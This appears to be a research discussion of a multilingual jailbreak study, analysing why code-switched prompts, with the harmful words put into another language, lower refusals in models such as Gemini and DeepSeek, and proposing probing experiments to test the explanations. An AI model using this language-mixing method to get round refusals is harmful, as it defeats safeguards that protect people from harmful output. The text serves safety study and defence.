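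The Minionese study reports that code-switching raises compliance in every tier, but that compliance rises less towards Tier 4 than it does with full translation. Its limitations section describes the links between behaviour and mechanism as correlational and leaves direct verification of the language-identification hypothesis to future work.

A simpler explanation that fits the same pattern is a failure of comprehension. Most of each code-switched prompt is in English, but the words that make the request harmful are in the other language. A model that can't interpret those words still receives an ordinary English request to write something, and may respond only to that part. Compliance would then rise in languages the model handles poorly, but less steeply than with full translation because the English part stays the same. Many of the answers might also be harmless.

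The results of Zhou and colleagues also fit this explanation better than a general disruption of language identification. In Gemini, translating one of the two parts of a request lowered refusals by an average of about 8 points for Chinese and 7 for Spanish. In DeepSeek, translating the same part into Spanish lowered them by 6. These effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Translating the other part had no detectable effect in either model. If a second language were enough to disrupt refusal, translating either part should have lowered refusals. The part with the larger effect is also longer, so the amount of translated text could still explain the difference.

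Activation studies on other models suggest that the language-identification hypothesis could still hold, but mainly in the late layers. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan found a shared harmfulness direction in the middle layers, where the language of a prompt was hardest to decode, so confusion about the language does not necessarily interfere with detecting harm. In Aya-23-8B, Trinley and colleagues found that the neurons that respond to language mixing are mostly in the last few layers, where they could affect refusal after the model has already detected harm. Such a downstream failure is the only type that Ifebi and colleagues did not find, but their published classification covers only fully translated prompts.

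Cohere Labs describes a similar idea, that language and refusal signals interact when a model can't settle on one language. The only evidence is a preliminary test with a single prompt, in which attention patterns became unstable after the researchers introduced another script. The project team says the result needs replication before it can be relied on.

Minionese already contains the prompts for a better test. Every harmful code-switched request is paired with a harmless one that mixes the same languages in the same place, so a probe can't separate them by detecting the mixture. Singh's truthfulness study, which covers two of the same model families, offers a suitable design.

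Applying this to harm would distinguish the proposed explanations. If code-switching affects only language identification, a harmfulness probe at the last token of the request should work about as well on mixed prompts as on English ones, while the refusal score at the end of the template should fall. If the models can't read the translated words, the probe's AUROC should fall too, most in Tier 4. If romanization makes the harm representation collapse, even a new probe trained on romanized pairs should do little better than guessing.
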